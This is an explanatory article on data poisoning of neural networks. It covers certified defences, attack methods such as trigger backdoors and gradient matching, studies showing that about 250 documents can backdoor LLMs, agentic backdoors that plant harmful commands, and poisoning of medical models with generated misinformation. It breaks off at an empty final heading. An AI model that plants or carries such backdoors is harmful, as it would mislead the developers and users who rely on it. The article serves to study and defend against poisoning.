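# Data poisoning of neural networks and the missing guarantees in defences against it

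## Poisoned training data and what a guarantee against it would say

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion, removal or alteration of training data to change how the trained model behaves. The threat exists because a neural network learns its behaviour from examples, and the organisations that train large networks rarely write those examples themselves. They scrape web pages, buy data from vendors and collect what users send in. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that people who build datasets often accept data from the outsiders whom ordinary computer security tries to keep out. An attacker may only need to place corrupted material on a website and wait for a scraper to collect it.

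Most defences have only tests to support them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, observed that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs on which much modern cryptography rests, and that developers adopt many mitigations because they appear to work in practice. A new attack can defeat these mitigations. A proof would be more useful, provided it established the right property, but the term "robustness guarantee" is used for several quite different statements.

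### How a network learns from examples

Suppose a neural network is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs. Each training example is a pair (x, y), where x is a photograph, represented as a list of numbers called features, and y is its label, "cat" or "dog". The network is a function f that turns x into a prediction, and its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. A loss function L measures how far a prediction is from the label. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Because this loss changes in jumps, training usually uses a smoother one that decreases gradually as the prediction improves.

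Training searches for parameters that make the average loss small, in the hope that a network which does well on a large enough sample will also do well on new cases. The standard search method, stochastic gradient descent, begins from some initial parameters and repeats one step many times. The training program takes a small batch B of examples and computes for each one the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise that example's loss fastest. It averages these gradients and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

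θ ← θ − α · (1/|B|) · Σ ∇L(f(x, θ), y), summing over the examples (x, y) in B

Here |B| is the number of examples in the batch, and α, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

One bad label can move a model's parameters away from the right answer. Suppose a model with a single parameter w predicts w·x, and its loss is the squared error (w·x − y)². Training starts at w = 1 with a batch of two examples, (x = 1, y = 2) and (x = 2, y = 4), which w = 2 would fit perfectly. The gradient for each example is 2x(w·x − y), which is −2 for the first and −8 for the second. Their average is −5, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the parameter moves from 1 to 1.5, closer to 2. If the label 4 is changed to −4, that example's gradient becomes 24, the average becomes 11, and the parameter moves to −0.1 instead. The bad label also affects later steps, because training computes every later gradient at the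 displaced value, even for clean examples. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) say in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* that proofs about poisoning are so hard because corrupted data may influence every parameter and, through the parameters, every prediction.

### What poisoning is not

A test-time attack, which many papers call an evasion attack, alters the input to a trained model but not the model's training data or parameters. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, small changes to an image have led vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Poisoning changes the parameters, so it can affect inputs that the attacker never touches.

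Prompt injection also leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The attacker writes instructions into text that a language model reads when it is in use. In the indirect form, that text is in a document or web page that an application fetches to help answer a question. The same page can poison a training set if a developer scrapes it, or act as a prompt injection if a trained assistant reads it during a search. The injection's direct effect lasts only while the page remains in the model's context. No guarantee about training data covers model poisoning, in which the attacker edits the parameters directly, for instance by publishing a tampered model for others to build on.

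Wrong labels are common even without an attack. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, lists human error, ambiguous cases, faulty annotation pipelines and failing sensors among the causes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) put the average error rate at 3.3% or more across the test sets of ten common datasets. Networks can tolerate many wrong labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled examples for each clean one in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and still obtained test accuracy above 90%, although training with this much noise needed considerably more data. If random labels fall evenly on the ten digits, then among every 101 labels about 11 are correct and about 10 name each of the wrong digits. The correct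 label is still slightly more common than any other, and the difference becomes detectable in a large sample.

The two-class case allows a short derivation. Suppose chance flips each label with probability η, below one half. A classifier whose true error rate is r then disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate

r(1 − η) + (1 − r)η = η + (1 − 2η)r

This quantity grows with r. With η at 20%, a classifier that errs on 5% of cases disagrees with 23% of the labels, and one that errs on 30% disagrees with 38%. The better classifier still disagrees with fewer labels, so a learner that simply minimises its errors on randomly mislabelled data can succeed, as Diochnos explains. An attacker, however, chooses which labels to change, so the wrong labels no longer affect good and bad classifiers equally. Diochnos gives a case in which a fairly modest poisoning budget leads the same kind of learner to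 a catastrophically bad result.

Accidental labelling errors can be analysed like an attack, by considering the worst effect they could have. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023) does this for linear classifiers, which separate classes by a weighted sum of the features. If any 1% of the training labels may be wrong, and nobody knows which, then 49.3% of the test predictions on the Income dataset are not robust, meaning that each could be changed by some relabelling within that 1%. A proof that covers every way of changing 1% of the labels applies to both accidental errors and attacks, whereas tolerance of random noise does not guarantee robustness to label changes chosen by an attacker.

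### Aims and budgets

Some attackers want to make a model perform worse overall. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack on SpamBayes, an email filter, in which the attacker filled spam messages with words from legitimate mail so that the retrained filter gave legitimate mail a higher spam score. Checking the model's accuracy usually reveals such widespread damage. A targeted attack is harder to notice because it aims to cause errors on a few chosen inputs while the model behaves normally on others. One such attack changed a speech recogniser's output when a particular person said a particular digit.

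A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model by poisoning its training data. It appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a small square of white pixels. Ordinary test images lack the trigger, so testing on them doesn't reveal the backdoor. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, add that deep networks have enough capacity to memorise poisoned examples with little loss of accuracy on clean ones. To use a backdoor, the attacker has to poison the training data and later put the trigger in an input.

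Each aim can be expressed as a measure of harm, J, computed from the trained parameters. For general damage, J might be the number of test cases the model gets wrong. For a targeted attack, it might be the number of chosen inputs to which the model assigns the attacker's label. For a backdoor, it might be the number of inputs the model gets wrong once the attacker has added a trigger.

The poisoning budget limits what an attacker can do to the training data. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) describe a bounded attacker who may select up to n training examples and change each one's features by at most ε and its label by at most ν. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single feature may move by more than ε, while under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the straight-line distance between the old and new feature lists. A class label either changes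 or does not, so ν = 1 permits a flip and ν = 0 forbids it. If ε = 0, the attacker can only relabel examples. If ν = 0, the attacker is "clean-label", which is realistic wherever someone else assigns the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware database, but antivirus software labels it.

A limit on the size of each change may be unrealistic where anyone can contribute data. The same paper therefore also considers an unbounded attacker, who may add or remove up to n examples with any content. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines the limits, so that a single budget can cover the number of corrupted examples, the size of the feature and label changes, and the change to the test input that a backdoor trigger requires.

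A threat model specifies the attacker's aim, budget and knowledge. A good one also specifies which attacks the defence does not cover. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the training set, can change any share of its labels below one half, and wants to lower accuracy. The defender trains several helper models to decide which examples to keep. The threat model excludes an attacker who can see those helpers, and the paper states that this case was not tested. Work on certificates tends to assume the attacker knows everything, including the model's design, its starting parameters and the order of the examples, so the result does not depend on secrecy.

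### The worst case over every dataset

Let D be the clean training set, T(D) the collection of all datasets into which the attacker could turn it within the budget, and M(D′) the parameters that training on a dataset D′ produces. The defender wants to know

max J(M(D′)), taken over every D′ in T(D)

which is the greatest harm that any permitted poisoning could cause. An attack experiment tries one D′, or a few hundred, retrains the model and records the harm. Whatever it finds, the true worst case is at least that bad. A certificate comes from the other side: it is a proof that the harm cannot exceed some bound for any D′ in T(D), including those that nobody has thought of. Suppose that on 100 test cases the best known attack causes 12 errors and a certificate rules out more than 30. The worst case then lies between 12 and 30, and better attacks and better proofs can narrow the gap from either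 end. When every defence test fails to cause harm, only the lower figure is low.

Training on every possible poisoned dataset is infeasible. An attacker who may flip exactly ten labels out of 1,000 can choose them in about 2.6 × 10²³ ways. At a billion training runs per second, checking them all would take about eight million years. With ten classes, each altered label could take any of nine wrong values, which raises the count to roughly 9 × 10³². If features can vary continuously, there are infinitely many possible datasets.

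A proof has to cover many datasets at once, and *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. A decision tree classifies by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree in the example has 13 training points, each a number labelled white or black, and asks only whether a number is at most 10. Seven white points and two black ones are at most 10, so the tree classifies the number 5 as white. The goal is to prove that it would still do so if an attacker had contributed up to two of the 13 points and those points were removed. Checking this directly means training 92 trees. But the split at 10 remains a best one whichever two points are removed. Among the points at or below 10, removing two white points leaves five white out of seven, a share of 0.71, and removing the two black ones leaves a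 share of 1. The white share stays within that range, so white keeps its majority. The paper's tool also tracks any other split that ties for best, so it never has to build the 92 trees one by one.

### Sound, complete and vacuous

A certification method is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it certifies everything that is robust. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a method that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete.

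Practical methods generally keep soundness and give up completeness. There are too many possible poisoned datasets to check individually, so these methods analyse a larger set of outcomes that is simpler to describe and includes every outcome the attacker can reach. If no outcome in this set is harmful, the attacker cannot cause harm and the certificate holds. A harmful outcome in the set may be one the attacker cannot reach, but the method must still withhold the certificate, even though the prediction may be robust. A missing certificate is therefore not evidence of a successful attack.

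When the larger set grows too large, the bound becomes vacuous, meaning that it is true but useless. Sosnin and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that earlier incomplete methods certified a test accuracy of 0% in every setting they tried, which they attribute to the small size of their datasets. Certified accuracy is the share of test cases that a proof shows to be classified correctly under every attack in the threat model, so a value of 0% doesn't rule out any level of accuracy under attack. Their own method is both sound and complete, but it requires a lot of computation. They demonstrated it only on linear models. In a label-flipping experiment with 100 training examples, it established the exact worst case within its one-hour limit for at most five flips.

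Soundness also holds only relative to the threat model. A valid certificate against ten flipped labels is silent about eleven.

### What the guarantee is about

The most mature body of work concerns a fixed model whose test input changes. For a given x, the proof establishes that

f(x′, θ) = f(x, θ) for every x′ within distance ε of x

This formula holds the parameters θ fixed and does not include the training data. If θ was learned from poisoned data, the proof is still valid, but it applies to the poisoned model. A network that has learned from corrupted labels to classify a certain kind of tumour as harmless might give the same wrong answer for every similar image.

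A guarantee against poisoning has to let the training data vary. In the definition that Drews and colleagues use, a learning procedure A, which turns a dataset into a classifier, is robust at the input x if

A(D′)(x) = A(D)(x) for every D′ in T(D)

The guarantee covers one input at a time and shows that the prediction would stay the same, not that it is correct. It can also apply to data that an attacker has already corrupted. For example, if the attacker flipped at most ten labels, the unknown clean dataset lies within ten flips of the one the defender holds. A guarantee covering all datasets within ten flips therefore includes the clean one, so the defender gets the prediction that clean data would have given.

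One can also seek a guarantee about the parameters of one trained model. Sosnin and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, look for a lower and an upper limit on each parameter such that training on any D′ in T(D) ends between them. In the one-parameter example above, an attacker who could set the second label anywhere from −4 to 4 could bring w, after one step, to any value from −0.1 to 1.5, and the prediction for x = 3 to any value from −0.3 to 4.5. The next step has to start from that whole range, not from a single number. Once the limits for the full training run are in hand,

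max J(M(D′)) over D′ in T(D) ≤ max J(θ′) over all θ′ within the limits

The right-hand side is easier to bound because datasets no longer appear in it, and the same limits apply to any test input and any attacker goal. The inequality can be loose, since the limits may allow combinations of parameter values that no dataset would produce. The result also holds for only one training run, because the proof fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples. A developer who retrains with a different random seed needs a new certificate.

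## How attacks are built and how many poisoned examples they need

To find a damaging dataset, an attacker has to anticipate what training will make of it, so one optimisation problem sits inside another. The victim chooses parameters that fit the data, and the attacker chooses data with the victim's choice in mind. For a targeted attack, Goldblum and colleagues set out the problem in a form equivalent to this:

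choose permitted poisoned examples P to minimise L(f(x\*, θ′), y\*),

where θ′ minimises the training loss on P and the clean data together

Here x\* is the input the attacker wants the model to misclassify, and y\* is the label the attacker wants the model to give it. An attacker who wants to make the model worse in general would instead maximise its average loss on test cases.

The one-parameter model from the previous section is simple enough to solve. It predicts w·x and trains on two examples, (x = 1, y = 2) and (x = 2, y = q), where the attacker may set the label q anywhere from −4 to 4. If training runs to completion, the squared error is smallest at

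w = (1·2 + 2·q) / (1² + 2²) = (2 + 2q)/5

Suppose the attacker wants the model to predict 0 for x = 3, where clean data would give 6. This requires w = 0, so the label q must be −1. The most extreme label, −4, would overshoot and give a prediction of −3.6. The attacker can find q with ordinary algebra because the formula for w gives the exact solution to the victim's training problem.

Goldblum and colleagues trace early attacks to work in 2012 on support vector machines, a simple kind of classifier. For these, the attacker can exactly solve the inner problem, which is to find the model that training on the poisoned data would produce. Neural networks have no such exact solution, so a 2017 method approximated the inner problem with several steps of gradient descent. It then worked backwards through those steps to calculate how changing a poisoned example would change the result. The method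 needed so much memory that it built one poisoned example at a time, and its inventors applied it only to a single-layer network. MetaPoison (2020) extended the approach to realistic networks, using several copies of a model at different stages of training so that the poison would have an effect throughout training, but it needed many graphics processors. Most other attacks replace the nested problem with an easier one.

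### The main families

Label flipping changes y and leaves x alone. The attacker decides only which examples to relabel and which class to give them.

A visible trigger needs no difficult optimisation either. In attacks such as BadNets (2017), the attacker adds a mark to some training images and may also change their labels to a chosen class. The attacker wants the trained model to assign any marked image to that class. Among the poisoned images the mark predicts the label perfectly, so training can lower the loss by learning to associate the mark with the class. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared this approach with label flipping on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The backdoors worked on 97% to 100% of marked images. The largest loss of accuracy on clean images was 3.3 percentage points, in a run where 20%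 of the training set was poisoned. The models included logistic regression and random forests, so the weakness is not limited to neural networks.

Other attacks keep every label correct and alter the images slightly. Feature collision exploits the fact that a network converts an image into internal features, written g(x), before it classifies it. The attacker starts from an ordinary image b of the class y\* and looks for an altered image x that minimises

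‖g(x) − g(x\*)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term brings the altered image close to the target in the network's internal features, the second keeps it looking like b, and the weight β balances the two. A person inspecting the result sees a correctly labelled picture, but training on it makes the network assign the region around x\* to b's class. Convex polytope attacks surround the target with several such images, and a refinement called Bullseye Polytope places the target at their centre. The hidden-trigger backdoor replaces x\* with an image that carries the trigger, so the trigger is never visible in the training data.

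Gradient matching comes closer to the nested problem without simulating a whole training run. Let p be the gradient of the training loss on the poisoned examples and a the gradient of the loss that the attacker wants to lower. A training step on the poisoned examples moves the parameters by −αp, which changes the attacker's loss by approximately

−α (a · p)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product a · p is positive, and the victim's training lowers the attacker's loss. The attacker therefore adjusts the poisoned images until the gradients align. Witches' Brew (2020) introduced this objective and, according to Goldblum and colleagues, was the first targeted poisoning attack to work on a network trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The approximation holds only near the parameters at which the attacker calculated the gradients, so the attack's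 success depends on the gradients staying aligned during training.

### Whether published attacks survive a change of set-up

Most of these results came from small image classifiers, and each research group chose its own network, training method and budget. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the original tests of four attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. They ran 100 trials of each with randomly chosen targets, then changed one feature of the test at a time.

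Success rates often fell sharply when the test conditions changed. In the rebuilt trials, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and convex polytope's from 88% to 19% when the victim trained with stochastic gradient descent and randomly flipped and cropped the images, both standard practices. The hidden-trigger backdoor's rate fell from 69% to as low as 18% when the victim used ResNet-18, a more common network than the one in the original test. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time if the target photograph was mirrored, a serious weakness for an attack on physical objects that cameras capture from many angles. Some images meant to look inconspicuous were also badly distorted, including a cat that was no longer recognisable.

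The researchers then built a common benchmark in which attackers could change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 255. In its fine-tuning tests, the victim took a network already trained on other images and adapted its last layer to 2,500 new ones, of which 25 were poisoned. In the tests where the victim trained a network from scratch, the attacker could poison 500 images. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 in percent.

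| Attack | Rebuilt original test | Fine-tuning, network known to attacker | Fine-tuning, network unknown | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | not run | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Witches' Brew | not run | not run | not run | 26 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

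Every attack tested against an unknown network succeeded in less than 10% of trials. The ranking of attacks also changed with the task. On TinyImageNet, a harder image collection, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials and Witches' Brew in 32% when the network was trained from scratch with 250 poisoned images. The benchmark is good evidence that a published success rate does not carry over to other conditions, but weaker evidence that those conditions are safe, because it tested six existing methods and did not look for the best attack on each victim network.

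### The near-constant-number study

Researchers usually expressed the amount of data an attacker could poison as a percentage of the training data. This makes larger language models look harder to attack, because developers train them on more text. An attacker who needs to poison 0.1% of the text would have to supply far more poisoned text for a larger model.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents placed at random in the training text. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, which came to about 260 billion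 tokens for the largest. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. This gave 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents, each trained with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document consisted of a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

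To measure the effect, the team gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. If a text has N tokens and the model gives them probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, by which point the text had visibly deteriorated. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

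With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250 or 500, it succeeded at every size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The size of the effect still varied between models. In the curves Anthropic published with its account of the study, 250 documents produced an increase of about 240 in the smallest model and 400 or more in the larger ones. With 500 documents, all four models ended between about 355 and 460.

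The team then tried a different behaviour on Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack had similar success rates in runs that had encountered the same number of them. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs to encounter poison over a certain number of successive training steps, as well as in a certain total amount.

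Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task, gave a similar picture. Here the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. If n is the size of the dataset and b the number of poisoned examples, the team's fitted curve for the success rate is

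0.86 · n^(−0.86^b)

The fitted curve reaches 80% at about 30 poisoned examples for a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 for one of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the curve only summarises these runs. The number needed also depended on the training settings. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, it rose from 20 to 90 as they reduced the learning rate by a factor of 16.

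The main experiment planted a mostly harmless behaviour, writing gibberish. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to make models write insecure code or bypass their safety training. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the pattern continues well beyond that size. The team also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the full training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a small simulation, they taught the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the language-switching backdoor almost disappeared. But that training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who did not know what the attacker had planted could not count on doing the same.

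### Later tests with harmful behaviours and further training

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested the count hypothesis on an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to other software. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to plant a hidden harmful action, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, again predicted success. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half the data. The number needed may stay roughly constant as clean data grows but still differ greatly between behaviours.

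The proportion also affected how often models misbehaved without the trigger. Clean examples did not prevent the backdoor, but they helped confine it to prompts containing the trigger. Where poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. Where poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did.

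Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a planted behaviour survives later training. They trained three models from scratch on poisoned text, then turned each one into an agent using only clean data. The planted behaviour was to produce a harmful command, and an attack counted as a success if the model did so at least once in 32 attempts. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the behaviour survived every later stage, and the success rate for one kind of trigger rose from 13.1% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. All three models had trained on 100 billion tokens, so the larger ones did not see more poison.

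Attacks with fewer poisoned documents worked much less well. In a test with a different trigger on the largest model, 2,500 poisoned documents produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% for 200 times as many. An intermediate number did slightly worse than the smallest, which the researchers attribute to chance because they trained only one model at each level. These results do not contradict Souly and colleagues, who planted a simpler behaviour and measured it before any later training, but they show that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor.

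Larger models do not always retain more of the poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies poisoned text meant to make models favour one named entity over another without a trigger. The effect was roughly stable across model sizes before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. After tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. The two experiments differ in the planted behaviour, the later training and the range of model sizes, so comparing them does not establish how persistence changes with scale.

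### Why count and fraction give different pictures of risk

If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the training text, the attack would take about 7,000 documents for Souly and colleagues' smallest model and 155,000 for their largest, at the average length of the documents they used. Larger datasets would then be harder to poison. But if 250 documents are enough whatever the size of the dataset, collecting more text gives no protection. It may even help the attacker, because the developer draws on more places where someone could plant poisoned documents.

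Which measure is appropriate depends on the attacker's aim. For general damage, clean and poisoned examples compete over the same inputs. If a fraction ε of the data is poisoned, the average training loss is

(1 − ε) · (clean loss) + ε · (poison loss)

Near its minimum θ₀, a smooth clean loss with one parameter looks like ½h(θ − θ₀)² plus a constant, where h measures how sharply the curve bends. If a small fraction ε of the training data is poisoned and the poison loss has gradient s at θ₀, the minimum of the mixture moves by about −εs/h and the clean loss rises by about ε²s²/(2h). Halving ε would therefore cut the damage to a quarter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove a general version of this result in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. When they trained language models on partly corrupted text, the damage also followed a power of ε, but the exponent was not a whole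 number and varied with model size and training time. They propose that rare, extreme examples break the smoothness assumed above. The poisoned fraction predicts the damage in both the theory and the experiments.

When a backdoor's trigger is rare, clean documents hardly ever contain it, so training on them does little to undo what the model learned about it from poisoned ones. This is a plausible but unproven explanation for why the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant. Souly and colleagues point to another possible factor. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of the poisoned examples by extra clean text.

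The number of poisoned examples and their share of the dataset are not enough to specify an attack, because other training conditions can decide whether it works. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poisoned share of an image dataset at 1% and changed the dataset's size, they found no consistent trend across attacks. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) kept both the number and the share fixed in one experiment. Each run trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, to see whether it would reply in German after a trigger. With batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples, none of the nine runs produced any German. With batches of 256, the rate of German replies peaked at 24%, 2% and 24% in the three runs. The backdoor also depended on the clean data, appearing when the clean examples included number sequences but not when they consisted entirely of general instructions.

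### What a successful attack proves

A successful attack shows that the worst case is at least that bad, even if the poisoned dataset is not typical. Souly and colleagues refuted the idea that a backdoor always requires poisoning a fixed percentage of the data, and a few models would have been enough to refute it.

The experiment does not measure how common or likely poisoning is, because the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves and supplied the trigger afterwards. The 92.7% that Hu and colleagues report, for example, is for a model that was already poisoned and prompts that already contained the trigger. Estimating the risk to a deployed system would also require knowing how often attackers try, how often their material enters the training data and escapes removal, and how often the trigger appears in use. Anthropic argues that attackers have been limited mainly by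 access to data that a developer will collect, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer. If so, needing 250 documents instead of thousands makes an attack less work but does not remove its main obstacle.

The failure of one attack does not show that a better-designed one would fail. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing poisoned documents, keeping the model, the trigger and the poisoned share of the training text the same. The attack succeeded on 3.2% of prompts with one design and 92.7% with the other.

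## Experiments on medical models

Bad medical advice is harder to measure than gibberish produced after a trigger. It can be fluent and plausible, so someone has to read and judge it. Unlike most backdoor studies, the main experiments on medical language models use no trigger, so the poisoned model gives bad advice to anyone who asks about the affected topic. A test on that topic could expose the attack, but the developer would have to know which topic to test.

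### False articles in web text

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attacker who can publish web pages but has no access to the developer's systems. They first worked out which parts of The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, an outsider could corrupt if someone rebuilt it today. They classed PubMed's medical papers as stable because reviewers and editors control what enters. They classed Common Crawl, a collection of raw web pages, as vulnerable, along with GitHub and user-written subtitles. They counted Wikipedia as stable but noted that a well-timed edit could still get into a scrape. Most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile came from PubMed, but Common Crawl supplied a significant share, so an attacker could poison text on medical topics without passing peer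 review.

The team used GPT-3.5-turbo to write the false articles, and OpenAI's safeguards did not prevent it. They produced 5,000 articles for each of ten terms in an area of medicine, and a set of 50,000, averaging 600 tokens each, cost less than $100. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* puts the total at 150,000 articles, written within 24 hours. NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, mentions a fabricated study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia. An attacker could hide such a text in a page's code, where a scraper would collect it without visitors seeing it.

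In experiments described in the paper's supplement, Alber and colleagues first trained seven models from scratch with 1.3 billion parameters each, one on clean data and six with 0.5% or 1% of the training text replaced by false articles. They later tried much smaller amounts of misinformation about vaccines, including in a model with 4 billion parameters trained on about 105 billion tokens. They inserted the poison directly into the training batches, so the experiments do not test how many planted pages would get through a developer's collection and filtering.

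None of the models had learned to follow instructions, so the team gave each one the beginning of a sentence about some aspect of a medical concept, such as its treatment or risks, and let it continue for at least 30 tokens. They then read hundreds of these passages from poisoned and clean models and judged whether each could cause harm. This measures how often a model writes something dangerous, not how often a patient or doctor would believe it.

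The smallest amount of poison that significantly raised the rate of harmful passages was 0.001% of the training tokens. For the larger model, this was about one million tokens, or 2,000 articles. Futurism quotes the paper's result as "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". This almost certainly means 4.8 percentage points, because a relative rise of 4.8%, say from 10% of passages to 10.5%, would be far too small to detect in a few hundred passages.

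The paper also estimates that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, according to a quotation in Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*. This calculation assumes that the attacker must poison the same fraction of a larger dataset, which Souly and colleagues' results on gibberish call into question. The researchers poisoned their own models, which had 1.3 and 4 billion parameters, although NYU Langone's account says that they injected misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

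### Why the medical benchmarks missed the poison

The poisoned models matched the clean ones on the standard benchmarks, including MedQA (questions from medical licensing exams), MedMCQA (questions from entrance exams) and PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts, answered "yes", "no" or "maybe"). A language model's answer sometimes depends on the order of the choices, so the team also averaged each model's results over every ordering. This did not reveal the poisoning either.

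Part of the explanation is that a broad exam contains few questions on any one topic. MedQA's English test set has 1,273 questions. If 25 of them concern a poisoned topic and the attack makes the model fail them all, the total score falls by at most two percentage points. For a model that answers 30% of the questions correctly, the 95% margin of error from the choice of questions is about 2.5 points either way, so the drop would be easy to overlook. A multiple-choice exam also only tests how the model selects from answers that someone else wrote, whereas the reviewers found the harm in text that the model composed itself.

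### The knowledge-graph check

Alber and colleagues propose checking a poisoned model's output without changing the model. Their method compares each passage with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triplets of two concepts and the relation between them. GPT-4 first extracts the medical claims from the passage as triplets. A smaller model called MedCPT matches each part of a triplet to the closest entry in the graph, for example "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma". If the graph does not contain the resulting triplet, the check treats the claim as false. It reverses the verdict for negative claims. The graph has no entry stating that aspirin may treat haemorrhagic stroke, so the check accepts a passage saying that aspirin does not treat it.

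The graph, called BIOS, contains 416,302 triplets on 21,706 concepts, extracted automatically from PubMed. With it, the check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. But it classified only 78.1% of all passages correctly. If all three figures describe the same test set, they imply that about 715 of every 1,000 passages were harmful. The check would then have caught 657 of these and also flagged 161 of the 285 harmless ones, or 56%.

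False alarms would matter more in a deployed model, because most of its output would presumably be harmless. If 70 passages in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the check would catch about 64 of them and wrongly flag about 525 of the other 930, so many that a hospital could hardly act on the warnings.

Many of these false alarms probably come from true statements that the graph lacks or that GPT-4 extracts badly. The check reached an F1 score of 99.3% on triplets taken directly from the graph and scrambled versions of them, but 80.5% on individual triplets extracted by GPT-4. The F1 score combines the share of harmful claims caught with the share of flags that are correct. Replacing BIOS with UMLS, a graph that covers only about 11% of true relations, raised the share of harmful passages caught to 94.5% but lowered the share of correct flags to 72.1%. This kind of check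 may therefore work worst for rare conditions if the graph records few facts about them.

The team also tried three simpler remedies on the 4-billion-parameter models: instructing them to follow the best evidence and avoid harm, giving them a relevant PubMed abstract, and fine-tuning them on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced harmful output. The tests were small, and the researchers warn that results may differ for models trained to follow instructions, which would make better use of the instruction or abstract.

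### Fine-tuning on patient notes

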